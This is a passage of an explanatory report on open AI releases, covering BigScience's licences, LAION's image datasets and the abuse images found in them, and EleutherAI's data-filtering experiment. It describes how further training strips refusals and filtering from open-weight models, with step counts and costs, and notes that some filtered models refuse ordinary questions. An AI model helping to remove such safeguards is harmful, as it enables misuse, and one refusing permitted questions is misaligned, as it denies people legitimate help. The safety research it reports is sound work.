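BigCode, a follow-up to BigScience that built models for writing computer code, also restricted harmful uses. It released its StarCoder model in 2023 under a licence that lets people use, modify and sell the model but forbids listed uses. The licence expressly makes permission to use the model conditional on obeying these restrictions. This matters in the United States, where an appeals court decided in 2008 that breaking the conditions of an open source licence can infringe copyright, which is more serious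 than breaking a contractual promise. To keep information from getting lost, BigCode also requires users who share StarCoder to include its model card, and those who share a modified version to document their changes at least as well as the card documents the original.

### The open source objection

The first of free software's four freedoms is to run a program for any purpose, and a licence that forbids medical advice takes that freedom away. The Open Source Initiative began work on its definition of open source AI partly in response to RAILs, and the definition rules out such restrictions. One public database of software licences lists the BigScience (2022) licence as "Proprietary Free". BigScience accepted part of the distinction, calling BLOOM "open-access" and releasing the training code under a standard open source licence with no limits on use.

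The objection is also practical. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion that a BigScience member opened, a researcher in linguistic steganography complained about the rule that users must label machine-written text. Linguistic steganography hides secret messages in ordinary-looking sentences, and it fails if every sentence carries a label. A journalist or dissident might need such a tool. The ban on medical advice is also broad, and makes no exception for a clinic with no doctor to consult. Developers have also written many slightly different lists of restrictions, so anyone who combines several models has to work out which ones apply.

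Supporters reply that without such licences a cautious developer must choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it at all. One developer who had used a RAIL told McDuff and colleagues that writing a licence "would have required resources that we didn't have", so a ready-made text was useful. The supporters' argument fits developers who would otherwise have kept a model private, but it fits BigScience less well, because BigScience had always meant to release BLOOM and the licence only added limits to that release.

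### Which dangers BigScience considered

BigScience's documents repeatedly discuss bias, privacy, disinformation, surveillance, neglected languages and the concentration of AI in a few companies, and they also cover climate change. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that the electricity for BLOOM's final training run caused 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, compared with about 502 tonnes for GPT-3. BLOOM's emissions were lower largely because France relies mostly on nuclear power. Including emissions from making the machines and running them idle, the total was 81 tonnes.

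BigScience hardly addressed two other dangers. One is that a model might give someone a dangerous ability, such as making a weapon or attacking computer networks. The licence's ban on breaking the law would cover many such uses, but the licence does not name them, and BigScience had no tests for them comparable to its bias tests. The other is that people might lose control of a much more capable system. When EleutherAI's members compared their group with BigScience, they credited it with considering potential harms in its licence but found "little to no focus on technical AI alignment and AI existential risk". They also noted that outsiders needed an invitation to enter BigScience's chat server.

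Phang and colleagues were describing what set their own group apart, so they were not neutral, but they were well informed, as three of the five, including Stella Biderman, had contributed to BLOOM. Their criticism fairly describes BigScience's interests. It is less persuasive as a comparison of releases, because EleutherAI published GPT-J for any use despite its worries about catastrophe, while BigScience forbade some harmful uses even though it seldom discussed catastrophe.

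BigScience's best reply is that it dealt with the harms for which there was evidence. Researchers had shown that a list of banned words, meant to remove pornography from training text, also removed writing by gay people and writing in African American English. Others had found that models trained on pages popular on Reddit were biased towards American views. Nobody had comparable evidence in 2022 that a language model had helped build a weapon or escaped human control. BLOOM was also unlikely to do either, so a test for dangerous abilities would probably have found very little. It performed about as well as the original GPT-3. On a standard programming test, it solved 15.5% of the problems at the first attempt, about the same as EleutherAI's largest model, which was a ninth of its size.

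McDuff and colleagues saw the same priorities in 2025 among people who used their online tool to write more than 300 licences. The users often chose clauses against deception and malware and seldom chose clauses about war or physical injury. McDuff and colleagues think the users considered war and physical injury less likely rather than less serious.

The reply justifies the release of BLOOM better than it justifies the licence as a template for other developers. BigScience hoped that others would build on the licence's text, and they did, for far more capable systems. The licence is also perpetual and irrevocable, so BigScience cannot add newly discovered dangers to the terms for people who already have BLOOM. A licence works much better against some harms than others. It may well stop an insurer from discriminating or a police force from predicting crimes, because such organisations are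 easy to find and have lawyers. It will not stop somebody who wants help with a weapon, so BigScience would have needed to address that danger before uploading the model.

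## LAION's image datasets and Stable Diffusion

LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a German nonprofit run largely by volunteers, has the clearest connection to serious harm of any well-known noncommercial AI project. It collected almost six billion links to pictures on the web without asking permission and published the whole list, whereas BigScience asked some owners of its training text for permission and kept more than half of its datasets private. Stable Diffusion, the first powerful image generator that anyone could download, was trained on LAION's data, and some people used it to make sexual images of children.

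### How LAION collected the pictures

LAION grew out of a Discord server, as EleutherAI had. In early 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a program that scores how well a picture matches a caption, but not the 400 million captioned pictures used to train it. Other companies then built similar models and published neither the models nor the data. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, complained that this kind of research had ended up in a few industrial laboratories. They wanted to publish a dataset large enough for anyone to repeat the companies' work. LAION released LAION-400M, with about 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, in August 2021, and LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion pairs, in 2022.

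The volunteers began with Common Crawl, a public archive that copies around three billion web pages a month. Many pages give each picture a short description, called alt text, for blind readers. A program collected each picture's web address and alt text. About 300 small rented computers then downloaded the pictures, each working through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that speed, downloading 50 billion pictures takes roughly four to six months. Members of the Discord server helped by running parts of the job on their own computers.

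LAION then used CLIP to filter the pairs. CLIP turns a picture and its caption into two lists of numbers of the same length, which point in similar directions if the picture and caption match. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored at least 0.26, which removed about 90% of the 50 billion. There were too many pictures for people to check by hand, so most were checked only with CLIP.

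LAION-5B is a very long table. Each row gives a picture's web address, caption and dimensions, its CLIP score, and estimates of whether it is pornographic or has a watermark. The table contains no pictures, so anyone who wants to train a model on them has to download them from the original websites.

To show that the data was good, Schuhmann and colleagues trained copies of CLIP on LAION-400M using a publicly funded supercomputer at Jülich in Germany. On a standard object-recognition test, their copy of the largest CLIP model was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for OpenAI's original. LAION also received money and free storage from two companies, Hugging Face and the London start-up Stability AI.

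### Tags and warnings

LAION tried to delete illegal pictures but only labelled offensive ones. Its pornography detector flagged about 3% of LAION-5B, and users could choose whether to leave those pictures out. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that they kept offensive material so that researchers could study how to clean up datasets. They said LAION-5B was not a finished product, strongly recommended using it only for academic research, and advised against using it in working systems without carefully investigating the resulting models. This was only advice, however, and the same paper cites Stable Diffusion, which a company had already released to the public, as evidence that the dataset was useful.

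LAION had an early warning from *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), which reported in October 2021 that LAION-400M contained explicit pictures and captions of rape, pornography, racist slurs and "malign stereotypes". Schuhmann and colleagues said those findings led them to improve the labels in LAION-5B and add the watermark detector. They did not remove the offensive material, and the new dataset was almost fifteen times as large. Birhane and other researchers continued the work in *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), which investigated hateful content.

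Google reached a stricter conclusion from similar evidence. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), Google trained the first version of its image generator, Imagen, on LAION-400M. Its developers examined the dataset, found pornography, slurs and stereotypes, and judged it unfit for public use. Google never released that model. The company had a reputation to protect and could do without one research project, whereas LAION existed to publish datasets.

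### From dataset to product

Robin Rombach and colleagues, most of them at a university in Munich, developed the method behind Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that a program has added to pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written description. Doing this for every pixel takes a lot of computing, so Rombach's group compressed each picture into a much smaller set of numbers, ran the diffusion on those, and expanded the result at the end. This saved enough computing for the finished model to run on a home computer with a good graphics card.

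| Contributor | Type | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Nonprofit | Archive of web pages |
| OpenAI | Company | CLIP, which LAION used to select pictures |
| LAION | Nonprofit | Links and captions |
| Rombach's group | Mostly university researchers | The method |
| Stability AI | Company | Computing time, money for LAION and the public release |

The developers trained Stable Diffusion on three subsets of LAION-5B: images with English captions, high-resolution images, and images that a program had rated as attractive. Stability AI released the weights on 22 August 2022 under a licence like BLOOM's that forbade exploiting or harming minors.

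OpenAI had announced its image generator, DALL-E 2, on 6 April. It kept the weights on its servers, blocked some requests and let people in gradually from a waiting list. Less than five months later, anyone who objected to those limits could download Stable Diffusion instead. OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 28 September, five weeks after Stability AI's release. It may have been ready to do so anyway, but in 2019 a senior member of the company admitted that rival models contributed to its decision to release GPT-2.

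Stability AI had a service to sell, so its decision to release Stable Diffusion openly fits the claim that profit makes developers reckless. But it could not have trained the model as it did without a nonprofit's data and a university group's method, and both groups also wanted an open release.

### The Stanford investigation

David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began looking for child abuse images in LAION-5B in September 2023. The AI researcher Alex Champandard had found an entry with a Spanish caption that seemed to describe such an image, but had been unable to get anyone to act. American law forbids most researchers to view this material, so Thiel needed a way to find it without viewing it. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about his five-stage method in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

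1. Thiel used LAION's own pornography scores to pick the likeliest entries, and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA. This Microsoft service fetches a picture, computes a kind of fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images.
2. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view them, and they discarded any false alarms.
3. Using CLIP's numbers, he searched the dataset for pictures similar to the confirmed ones. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
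4. A program from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, looked for abuse images that nobody had catalogued, and the Canadian staff checked those it rated most likely.
5. He compared exact fingerprints in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

In December, Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he had found many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and many newly identified ones. Outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of the 3,226 suspected instances, or about one in every 5.8 million entries. About 30% of the links he checked no longer worked. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number might be two to five times what he had found, but called this a gut feeling.

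LAION later argued that the number was small and well established. In 2024 it compared exact fingerprints of its pictures with lists from Thiel, the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery and has it taken down. LAION (2024) reported 2,236 matches and called this an upper limit, since many of the links were probably dead. The figure is an upper limit only for exact copies of known images, because the lists cover only images that those organisations already know about, and an exact fingerprint no longer matches if someone has cropped or resaved the picture.

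Either number is high, considering how many of these images LAION could have kept out. Thiel thinks a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION remove every known abuse image while assembling the dataset. LAION instead used CLIP to look for pictures that matched a list of keywords. One was "underaged", a legal term that works poorly with a model trained on pictures and that people who post such images are unlikely to use. LAION knew that the filter might fail. 404 Media found that LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, had written in the group's public chat in 2021 that LAION had tried to remove links to illegal pictures but could not promise that none were left.

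Inexperience is probably a better explanation for the lapse than a shortage of money. LAION obtained the fingerprint lists in 2024 by working with the organisations that keep them, and nothing suggests that it had tried to do so before the first release. Fortune (2023) quoted the judgement that the dataset's builders were "AI enthusiasts" who knew little about the available safety measures. Large internet companies usually employ people who deal with abuse images every day, as Thiel had at Facebook. Those companies don't catch everything either, and some of the abuse images in LAION-5B came from mainstream social media sites.

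LAION deserves credit for making its data public, because Thiel could not have examined it otherwise. He suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but nobody outside OpenAI could run the same search on DALL-E 2's training images. A comparison based on published scandals is therefore biased against open developers, just as the lawsuits over the Pile were.

### Withdrawing and cleaning the dataset

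LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. It complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg rather than from Stanford. The complaint is reasonable, since security researchers normally warn an organisation privately before they tell the press, and Stanford had been working on the problem for months. But LAION and Hugging Face had been slow to act on an earlier warning. 404 Media reports that a user flagged a caption about paedophilia to Hugging Face in August 2022, and that a LAION engineer did not reply until March 2023. By then the link was dead, and the engineer removed the entry.

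Cleaning the dataset was difficult because many people had copies of the original. If LAION had deleted the illegal links and published the rest, anyone with a copy could have compared the two versions to get a list of links to abuse images. Thiel had at first hoped to remove the links, but came to think that websites should stop offering the datasets altogether.

LAION solved this by deleting far more than it needed to. On 30 August 2024 it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. It removed the 2,236 matches, as well as 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose children's private information. It also removed tens of millions of other entries that its filters had flagged as suspicious, so the illegal links are hidden among harmless ones in the list of deletions. Anyone who still had the old dataset could use that list to clean it.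 A stricter edition also omits most pornography, with about 176 million entries removed in all.

Users now had to state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research before downloading it. LAION could have required this in 2022, when it only recommended academic use. LAION also advised other developers to get fingerprint lists from child-safety organisations, because the best automatic filters were not reliable enough on their own.

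### Models that nobody could correct

The cleaned dataset did not change the models that people had already trained. Each training picture slightly changes a large share of a model's weights, and the changes from billions of pictures blend together, so no one can simply find a single picture in the weights and delete it. The surest way to remove the effect of a few thousand pictures is to retrain the model without them, but this leaves existing copies of the old model unchanged.

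Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless someone had added safeguards. Runway, a company that worked with Stability AI, had released that version in October 2022. By the time of his report, users had probably made thousands of new models from it, many to produce pornography. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024.

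Even a dataset free of abuse images would not have solved the problem. An image generator can combine ideas it has learned separately, so a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two. According to Thiel's report, the abuse images probably had some effect on what the models could produce, but not necessarily a drastic one. They also made the models more likely to reproduce the features of real victims whose pictures appeared repeatedly.

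The people who trained the first models share the blame, because LAION's labels had worked fairly well. Most of the abuse images Thiel found had a pornography score above 90%, so leaving out every image with a high score would have removed most of the illegal material and most of the pornography. Thiel told Hendrix that the early versions of Stable Diffusion used all of it. Stability AI told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered part of the dataset and that version 1.5 was Runway's. The company may have meant its later versions, which Thiel agreed were somewhat better, though their makers disclosed less about the training data.

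Thiel said the carelessness arose because "everybody was rushing" to get the latest technology on the market. That describes Stability AI and its rivals, but LAION had nothing to market. It still published 5.85 billion image-text pairs within about a year of a public warning about its first 400 million.

### Abuse imagery made with AI

By late 2023 Thiel knew of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real schoolchildren. The amount of AI-made abuse material has grown since then. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the foundation's analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. According to the foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), 65% of the videos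 were in Category A, the most extreme category in British law.

These figures do not show which model made each image, or how much such material exists, because they depend on where the analysts search and what the public reports. The best evidence about the tools comes from Thorn, which observes the online communities where offenders exchange advice. In its contribution to Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Media Framework* (2024), Thorn wrote that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular for making this material two years after the release.

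People choose Stable Diffusion for this because no company can refuse or report their requests when they run it at home, and because they can train it further on photographs of a particular child. Stability AI filtered the requests and pictures on its own service, but those filters did not apply to downloaded copies.

The rise in videos is harder to connect to LAION. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes still pictures, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that the growing availability of open-source video models in 2025 may have contributed. Offenders now have other open models, and some would have found one eventually even if LAION had never existed. But LAION's data helped them get one in 2022, before child-safety organisations and lawmakers had prepared for it.

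### The charge of data laundering

In September 2022 the writer and programmer Andy Baio accused AI companies of "data laundering". He argued that a company that wants to train a product on other people's work can pay a nonprofit to collect the data and a university to train the model. If a copyright owner sues, the defendants are researchers rather than a business, and courts usually treat researchers more leniently. Nieman Lab (2022) quotes his conclusion that this arrangement "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability".

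Stable Diffusion fits the description well. Stability AI helped pay for LAION-5B, provided the computing for the model, and then sold access to it. This does not prove that anyone set up LAION for that purpose. LAION's volunteers had published LAION-400M a year before Stable Diffusion came out, and Stability AI's competitors could use the data on the same terms.

LAION came closest to replying in its 2024 announcement, which does not mention Baio. LAION accepts that companies often train on open datasets, but says that scientists need such data to check and repeat one another's work, which they cannot do when a company keeps its dataset secret. It takes full responsibility for the accuracy of what it publishes, but adds that a nonprofit with limited resources cannot "single-handedly rectify all publicly available online information". This is a good case for open data in general, but LAION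 does not address why a company that profits from the data should leave the checking to a group with so few resources.

The accountability part of Baio's charge gained support after Thiel's report. LAION told 404 Media that its dataset offered only links to the public web. Stability AI pointed to Runway, and Hugging Face said that users were responsible for what they uploaded and that the dataset held web addresses rather than pictures. Each statement was accurate but incomplete. With the work divided among so many organisations, nobody had properly checked the pictures before training or accepted responsibility for the finished model.

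### The German copyright case

The question of legal liability is before the German courts. In 2023, the stock photographer Robert Kneschke asked LAION to remove his pictures from its datasets. LAION replied that his claim was unjustified and billed him about $979. Kneschke then sued over one photograph. LAION had downloaded a preview of it in the second half of 2021 from the website of his picture agency, whose terms of use banned automated programs.

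German copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to obtain information from them. Under the general exception, anyone may copy lawfully accessible works unless the owner has reserved the right in machine-readable form. The research exception applies to organisations that do scientific research for noncommercial purposes, and owners cannot opt out of it.

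The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024 because LAION had copied the photograph for scientific research. The Higher Regional Court agreed on 10 December 2025 and also held that the general exception protected LAION. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the agency had written its ban in ordinary language, and the judges found that software in 2021 could not have interpreted it. They also held that commercial use of the dataset did not disqualify LAION from the research exception, because openly published results are available to companies too.

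The ruling gives companies limited protection, even though that last point seems to confirm Baio's fear. It covers the copy that LAION made while checking whether a picture matched its caption. LAION-5B contains only links, so a company that trains on it has to download the pictures itself and needs its own legal justification. A lawyer quoted by Law360 (2024) said the first ruling was not a general approval for training AI on copyrighted works. A nonprofit can lawfully give a company a list of pictures whose owners have opted out, but the company still has to respect the opt-outs when it downloads the pictures.

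A case from Hungary may make the nonprofit route less valuable. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, gave an opinion in a publisher's lawsuit against Google. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports his view that the general exception usually covers AI training, unless the developer takes works from obviously illegal sources. The court does not have to follow such opinions but often does. If it agrees, a company in the EU could train on most public pictures without a nonprofit's help.

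Kneschke has appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that LAION's download counted as a copy, and stressed that the case concerned only the making of the dataset, not later training. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not data mining, which involves large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining. According to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), the court will announce its decision on 17 December 2026. It may first refer questions about the underlying European directive to the European Court of Justice, which could delay a final ruling much longer.

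## Training models without dangerous knowledge: EleutherAI's 2025 experiment

LAION cleaned its dataset only after developers had trained models on the abuse images, and the cleaning did not change those models. In August 2025, EleutherAI published an experiment it had run with the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They removed text about a dangerous subject before training a model, a method called data filtering. They hoped that a model that had never learned the subject would be safer to give away.

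### Why refusals are a weak safeguard in an open model

Most developers make a model safer near the end of its training by showing it harmful requests and rewarding it for refusing. This changes how the model responds, but most of what it learned from its original training text stays in the weights, so people who download an open model can train it to stop refusing. They can also leave out any separate programs the developer uses to screen requests and answers.

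*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the experiment, reports that earlier protections against such tampering consistently failed within several hundred steps of further training, or fewer (a step is one small update to the weights). The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes, a little more cautiously, that the effort required varies and is not always clear. A firm that adapts an open model to its own documents can also weaken the model's refusals by accident.

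In a blog post accompanying its paper *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI complained that developers had mostly borrowed their safeguards from models that companies run behind an API. The group wanted to start instead from the intuition that a model without knowledge of how to make a bomb is of little use to a bomber, even if it never refuses a question.

### How the filter worked

The team chose biology because people often cite biological weapons as a danger of AI, and because specialists had already written a public test called WMDP-Bio. Its roughly 1,200 multiple-choice questions cover proxy knowledge, which is fairly harmless in itself but which someone working towards a biological weapon would probably need first. Since the test contained nothing secret, the researchers could be open about most of their methods.

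The filter has two stages. The first uses a list of about 6,000 terms, which a language model drew up from 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio had collected. A program searches every document for these terms and passes those with fewer than two, about nine in ten, using almost no computation. The second stage is a classifier, a small model that the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell proxy knowledge from ordinary biology and general text. It is run only on the documents flagged in the first stage. For example, a newspaper report on a hospital outbreak might contain two listed terms, but the classifier could still let it through.

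The search covered more than 400 million documents and took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. The classifier used 0.83% of the computation that went into training a model, so the computation required is not a good reason for a developer to skip this step.

For the two main filtered models, however, the team used only the word list on most of the training text and removed every document it flagged, which came to 8.42% of the documents, or more than 30 million. The team used the classifier only on the last part of the training text, and only for one of the models. This removed 4.96% of the final documents for that model, which the team called weakly filtered, compared with 9.36% for the strongly filtered model. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about blunt filtering than about precise filtering.

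### Training the models

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as one of EleutherAI's Pythia models. The team trained each one from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first 500 billion came from a standard collection of web text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialist material. The team trained one model, the baseline, on all the documents. For the filtered models, it removed the flagged documents and used some of the remaining text twice to make up the total. All other settings were identical, so the team could attribute differences in the models' knowledge to the filter.

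That knowledge was harder to measure than expected. A program that always picks the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would score 25%. The team considered the baseline model trained once it scored just over 50%, so much of its score could have come from similar tricks. The researchers made two stricter versions of the test. For one, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the other, they had the model rate each possible answer to 1,076 questions without seeing the alternatives.

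### What the filtered models knew, and how long it lasted

The filtered models did about as well as chance when they had to rate each answer separately. On the multiple-choice version, filtering lowered the score less than circuit breaking, an alternative method that alters a trained model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when a forbidden subject comes up. The two methods differed much more once the team tampered with the models.

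| What the team did | Filtered models | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia text | No change | Protection quickly failed |
| Trained it further on relevant scientific papers | Still below the baseline after about 300 million tokens | Back to the baseline's level early on |
| Put the answer in the prompt | Nearly as good as the baseline | Much worse than the baseline |

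O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as the best earlier methods. They ran the hostile training for 10,000 steps, longer than in any comparable study they knew of.

The models did learn something from the attacks. By EleutherAI's own account, every model's score rose, although the filtered models still ended up noticeably below the baseline. Stephen Casper of the AI Security Institute, who led the tampering tests, therefore overstated the result when he said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2025) that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

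The filtered models also did about as well as the baseline on tests of general ability, which covered exam questions, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, although EleutherAI's post mentions a slight drop in exam scores with the strong filter. The group was surprised that it could discard so much text with so little effect, and concluded that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. But the exam comparison left out virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlap with the filtered material. A filtered model may well be noticeably worse at answering a medical student's questions about ordinary virology.

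### How much resistance is enough

Three hundred million tokens is about one part in 1,800 of the model's original training text. O'Brien and colleagues say this is "not a very large amount", and that someone who can run a hundred steps of further training can run thousands more at little extra cost. A later study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), put the computing cost of reversing the safeguard at less than $100.

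The better argument for the filter is that suitable text is scarce. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the material was relatively harmless. Someone who wanted to teach a model the truly dangerous parts would need experts to find or write the text, and enough knowledge to judge it. Maiwald and colleagues accept this, since their figure assumes that the attacker already has the data. But O'Brien and colleagues admit that nobody understands well how good such text has to be to work.

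EleutherAI therefore speaks of "resistance" rather than robustness, and hopes that resistance will be enough against people with little data. The filter would hardly hinder a government with its own weapons scientists. This seems at odds with the group's 2021 argument that the most dangerous 1% of actors would do nearly all the damage, since filtering helps only against the other 99%. Biology may differ from propaganda, the misuse that people worried about most in 2021, because a single person with modest means could do far more harm with a pathogen than with fake news.

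### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data does not stop the model from using information about it supplied in a prompt. To test this, the researchers took 1,000 abstracts from relevant papers and had an outside company's language model write a question about each. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the baseline when given them. Circuit breaking largely prevented the models from using the abstracts, and models with both filtering and circuit breaking were the best protected overall, but no model withstood further training combined with supplied text.

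How much this matters depends on what a person could do without the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool could also read it themselves. But a novice might still gain a lot from having a model explain the paper, and AI agents now search the web and work through what they find on their own.

The programmer who blogs as antirez argued in July 2026 that a model can take in only so much text at a time, so a model with no grounding in a subject would remain weak at it no matter what text people supplied. The argument has some merit, because a few abstracts can't replace an education in biology. But the limit is rising fast. Beam, an open-weight model that Reflection AI released in November 2026, accepts a million tokens at once, enough for several long textbooks.

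### Facts and behavior

Filtering works better for preventing some things than others. Other researchers had found that models trained without insults and similar toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these filtered models themselves and found no consistent gain in resistance to tampering.

The researchers hypothesize that the difference lies in how precise the unwanted content is. A model can learn rudeness, or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, from almost any text, and neither requires special facts. A laboratory technique appears in relatively few documents, and a model that has not read them can't easily guess it. If the researchers are right, filtering would have done little about the hate speech that Yannic Kilcher's bots posted on 4chan, since Kilcher supplied the hateful training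 data himself.

The team also tried to teach the models falsehoods. It had a language model write two versions of the relevant papers, one with subtle errors and one with gross errors, and added these to the last part of the training text. This did not suppress the knowledge much more than filtering had, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing answers.

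The results also come from a narrow kind of model, one that handled only text, had no training as a chatbot, and was weaker than other open models of its size. The test measured whether the model knew facts, not whether it could help somebody in a laboratory.

### Does filtering work on larger models?

Three studies from 2026 examined how the effect of filtering changes with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Neil Rathi works at Anthropic, and Alec Radford was the lead author of the GPT-2 paper. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models of that size are too weak to show dangerous abilities. They also filtered more finely than EleutherAI, removing individual words and phrases but keeping the rest of each document.

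Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had a stronger effect on larger models.

Rathi and Radford also tested a common objection, that a model has to understand a dangerous subject in order to recognise and refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained on data with individual words removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and was not noticeably more likely to refuse other questions. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. This is a drawback for EleutherAI's method, which also removes whole documents.

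*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extended the range to 5 billion parameters. Here too, the larger models learned less of the excluded subject and were harder to teach it through further training, while their general performance held steady. The study also tried confining a sensitive subject to a separate part of the model instead of filtering it out. A developer could then delete that part before a public release and keep a complete version for vetted scientists, without training two models.

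In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), at the Swiss university EPFL, filtered medical text out of the training data and also pushed the model away from medical knowledge at intervals during training. At one billion parameters, a model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

These results are encouraging, but the largest model in the experiments, EleutherAI's, had 6.9 billion parameters, while Beam has 501 billion. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, but warns that researchers have not yet established which training text produces which abilities. A very capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from text on related subjects, and we can't learn from small models how often that would happen.

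### Evo 2 and other models of biology

Six months before EleutherAI's paper, the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, had used the same precaution in Evo 2, a model it intended people to use. Evo 2 learns from DNA as a language model learns from text. It was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, from more than 128,000 genomes. It can predict whether a mutation in a human gene is likely to cause disease and propose new stretches of DNA.

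The Arc Institute released Evo 2's weights, code and training data. According to the institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the scientists left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data because of safety risks, and made sure the model gave no useful answers about them. In practice, they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Researchers later found that further training could give Evo 2 some of the abilities the exclusion was meant to prevent, although nobody knows how an unfiltered version would have performed.

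Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the AI Security Institute, made that missing comparison for a different family of models, trained on proteins. They trained models of between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the data. The filtered models were worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, and this gap was wider for larger models, but their performance on other proteins hardly changed. Further training restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing for this cost less than $80 even for the largest model.

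EleutherAI's case rests largely on the scarcity of data, but that argument is much weaker here because biologists publish most of these sequences. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or the most sensitive data. They kept their own weights, data and fine-tuning code private.

Arc had commercial help with Evo 2. The chipmaker NVIDIA helped build the model, which was trained on more than 2,000 NVIDIA chips, and offers it through its own software for biologists. Companies have taken the same precaution. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the open version of its protein model, ESM3.

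### Which developers filter their data

Rathi and Radford say that most leading laboratories use at least basic filtering, and Maiwald and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples. It is hard to tell how much the filtering achieves. O'Brien and colleagues looked at companies' disclosures in 2025 and found no precise account of what any company had removed, how much it had removed, or how it had checked the result.

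The situation was not much clearer by late 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal and explicit content but leaves filters for particular dangers to future work. Its main safety figure, that Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests, applies only until a downloader alters the model. Thinking Machines, an American company that released two open-weight models in 2026, has thought further about the problem. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes research into whether a developer can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, and returns to the idea of staged release that OpenAI had tried with GPT-2.

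Filtering also appeals to people who disagree about open models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". In a reply, antirez, who thought Anthropic had misjudged where the danger lay, agreed that developers could leave out certain branches of science once models became dangerous enough.

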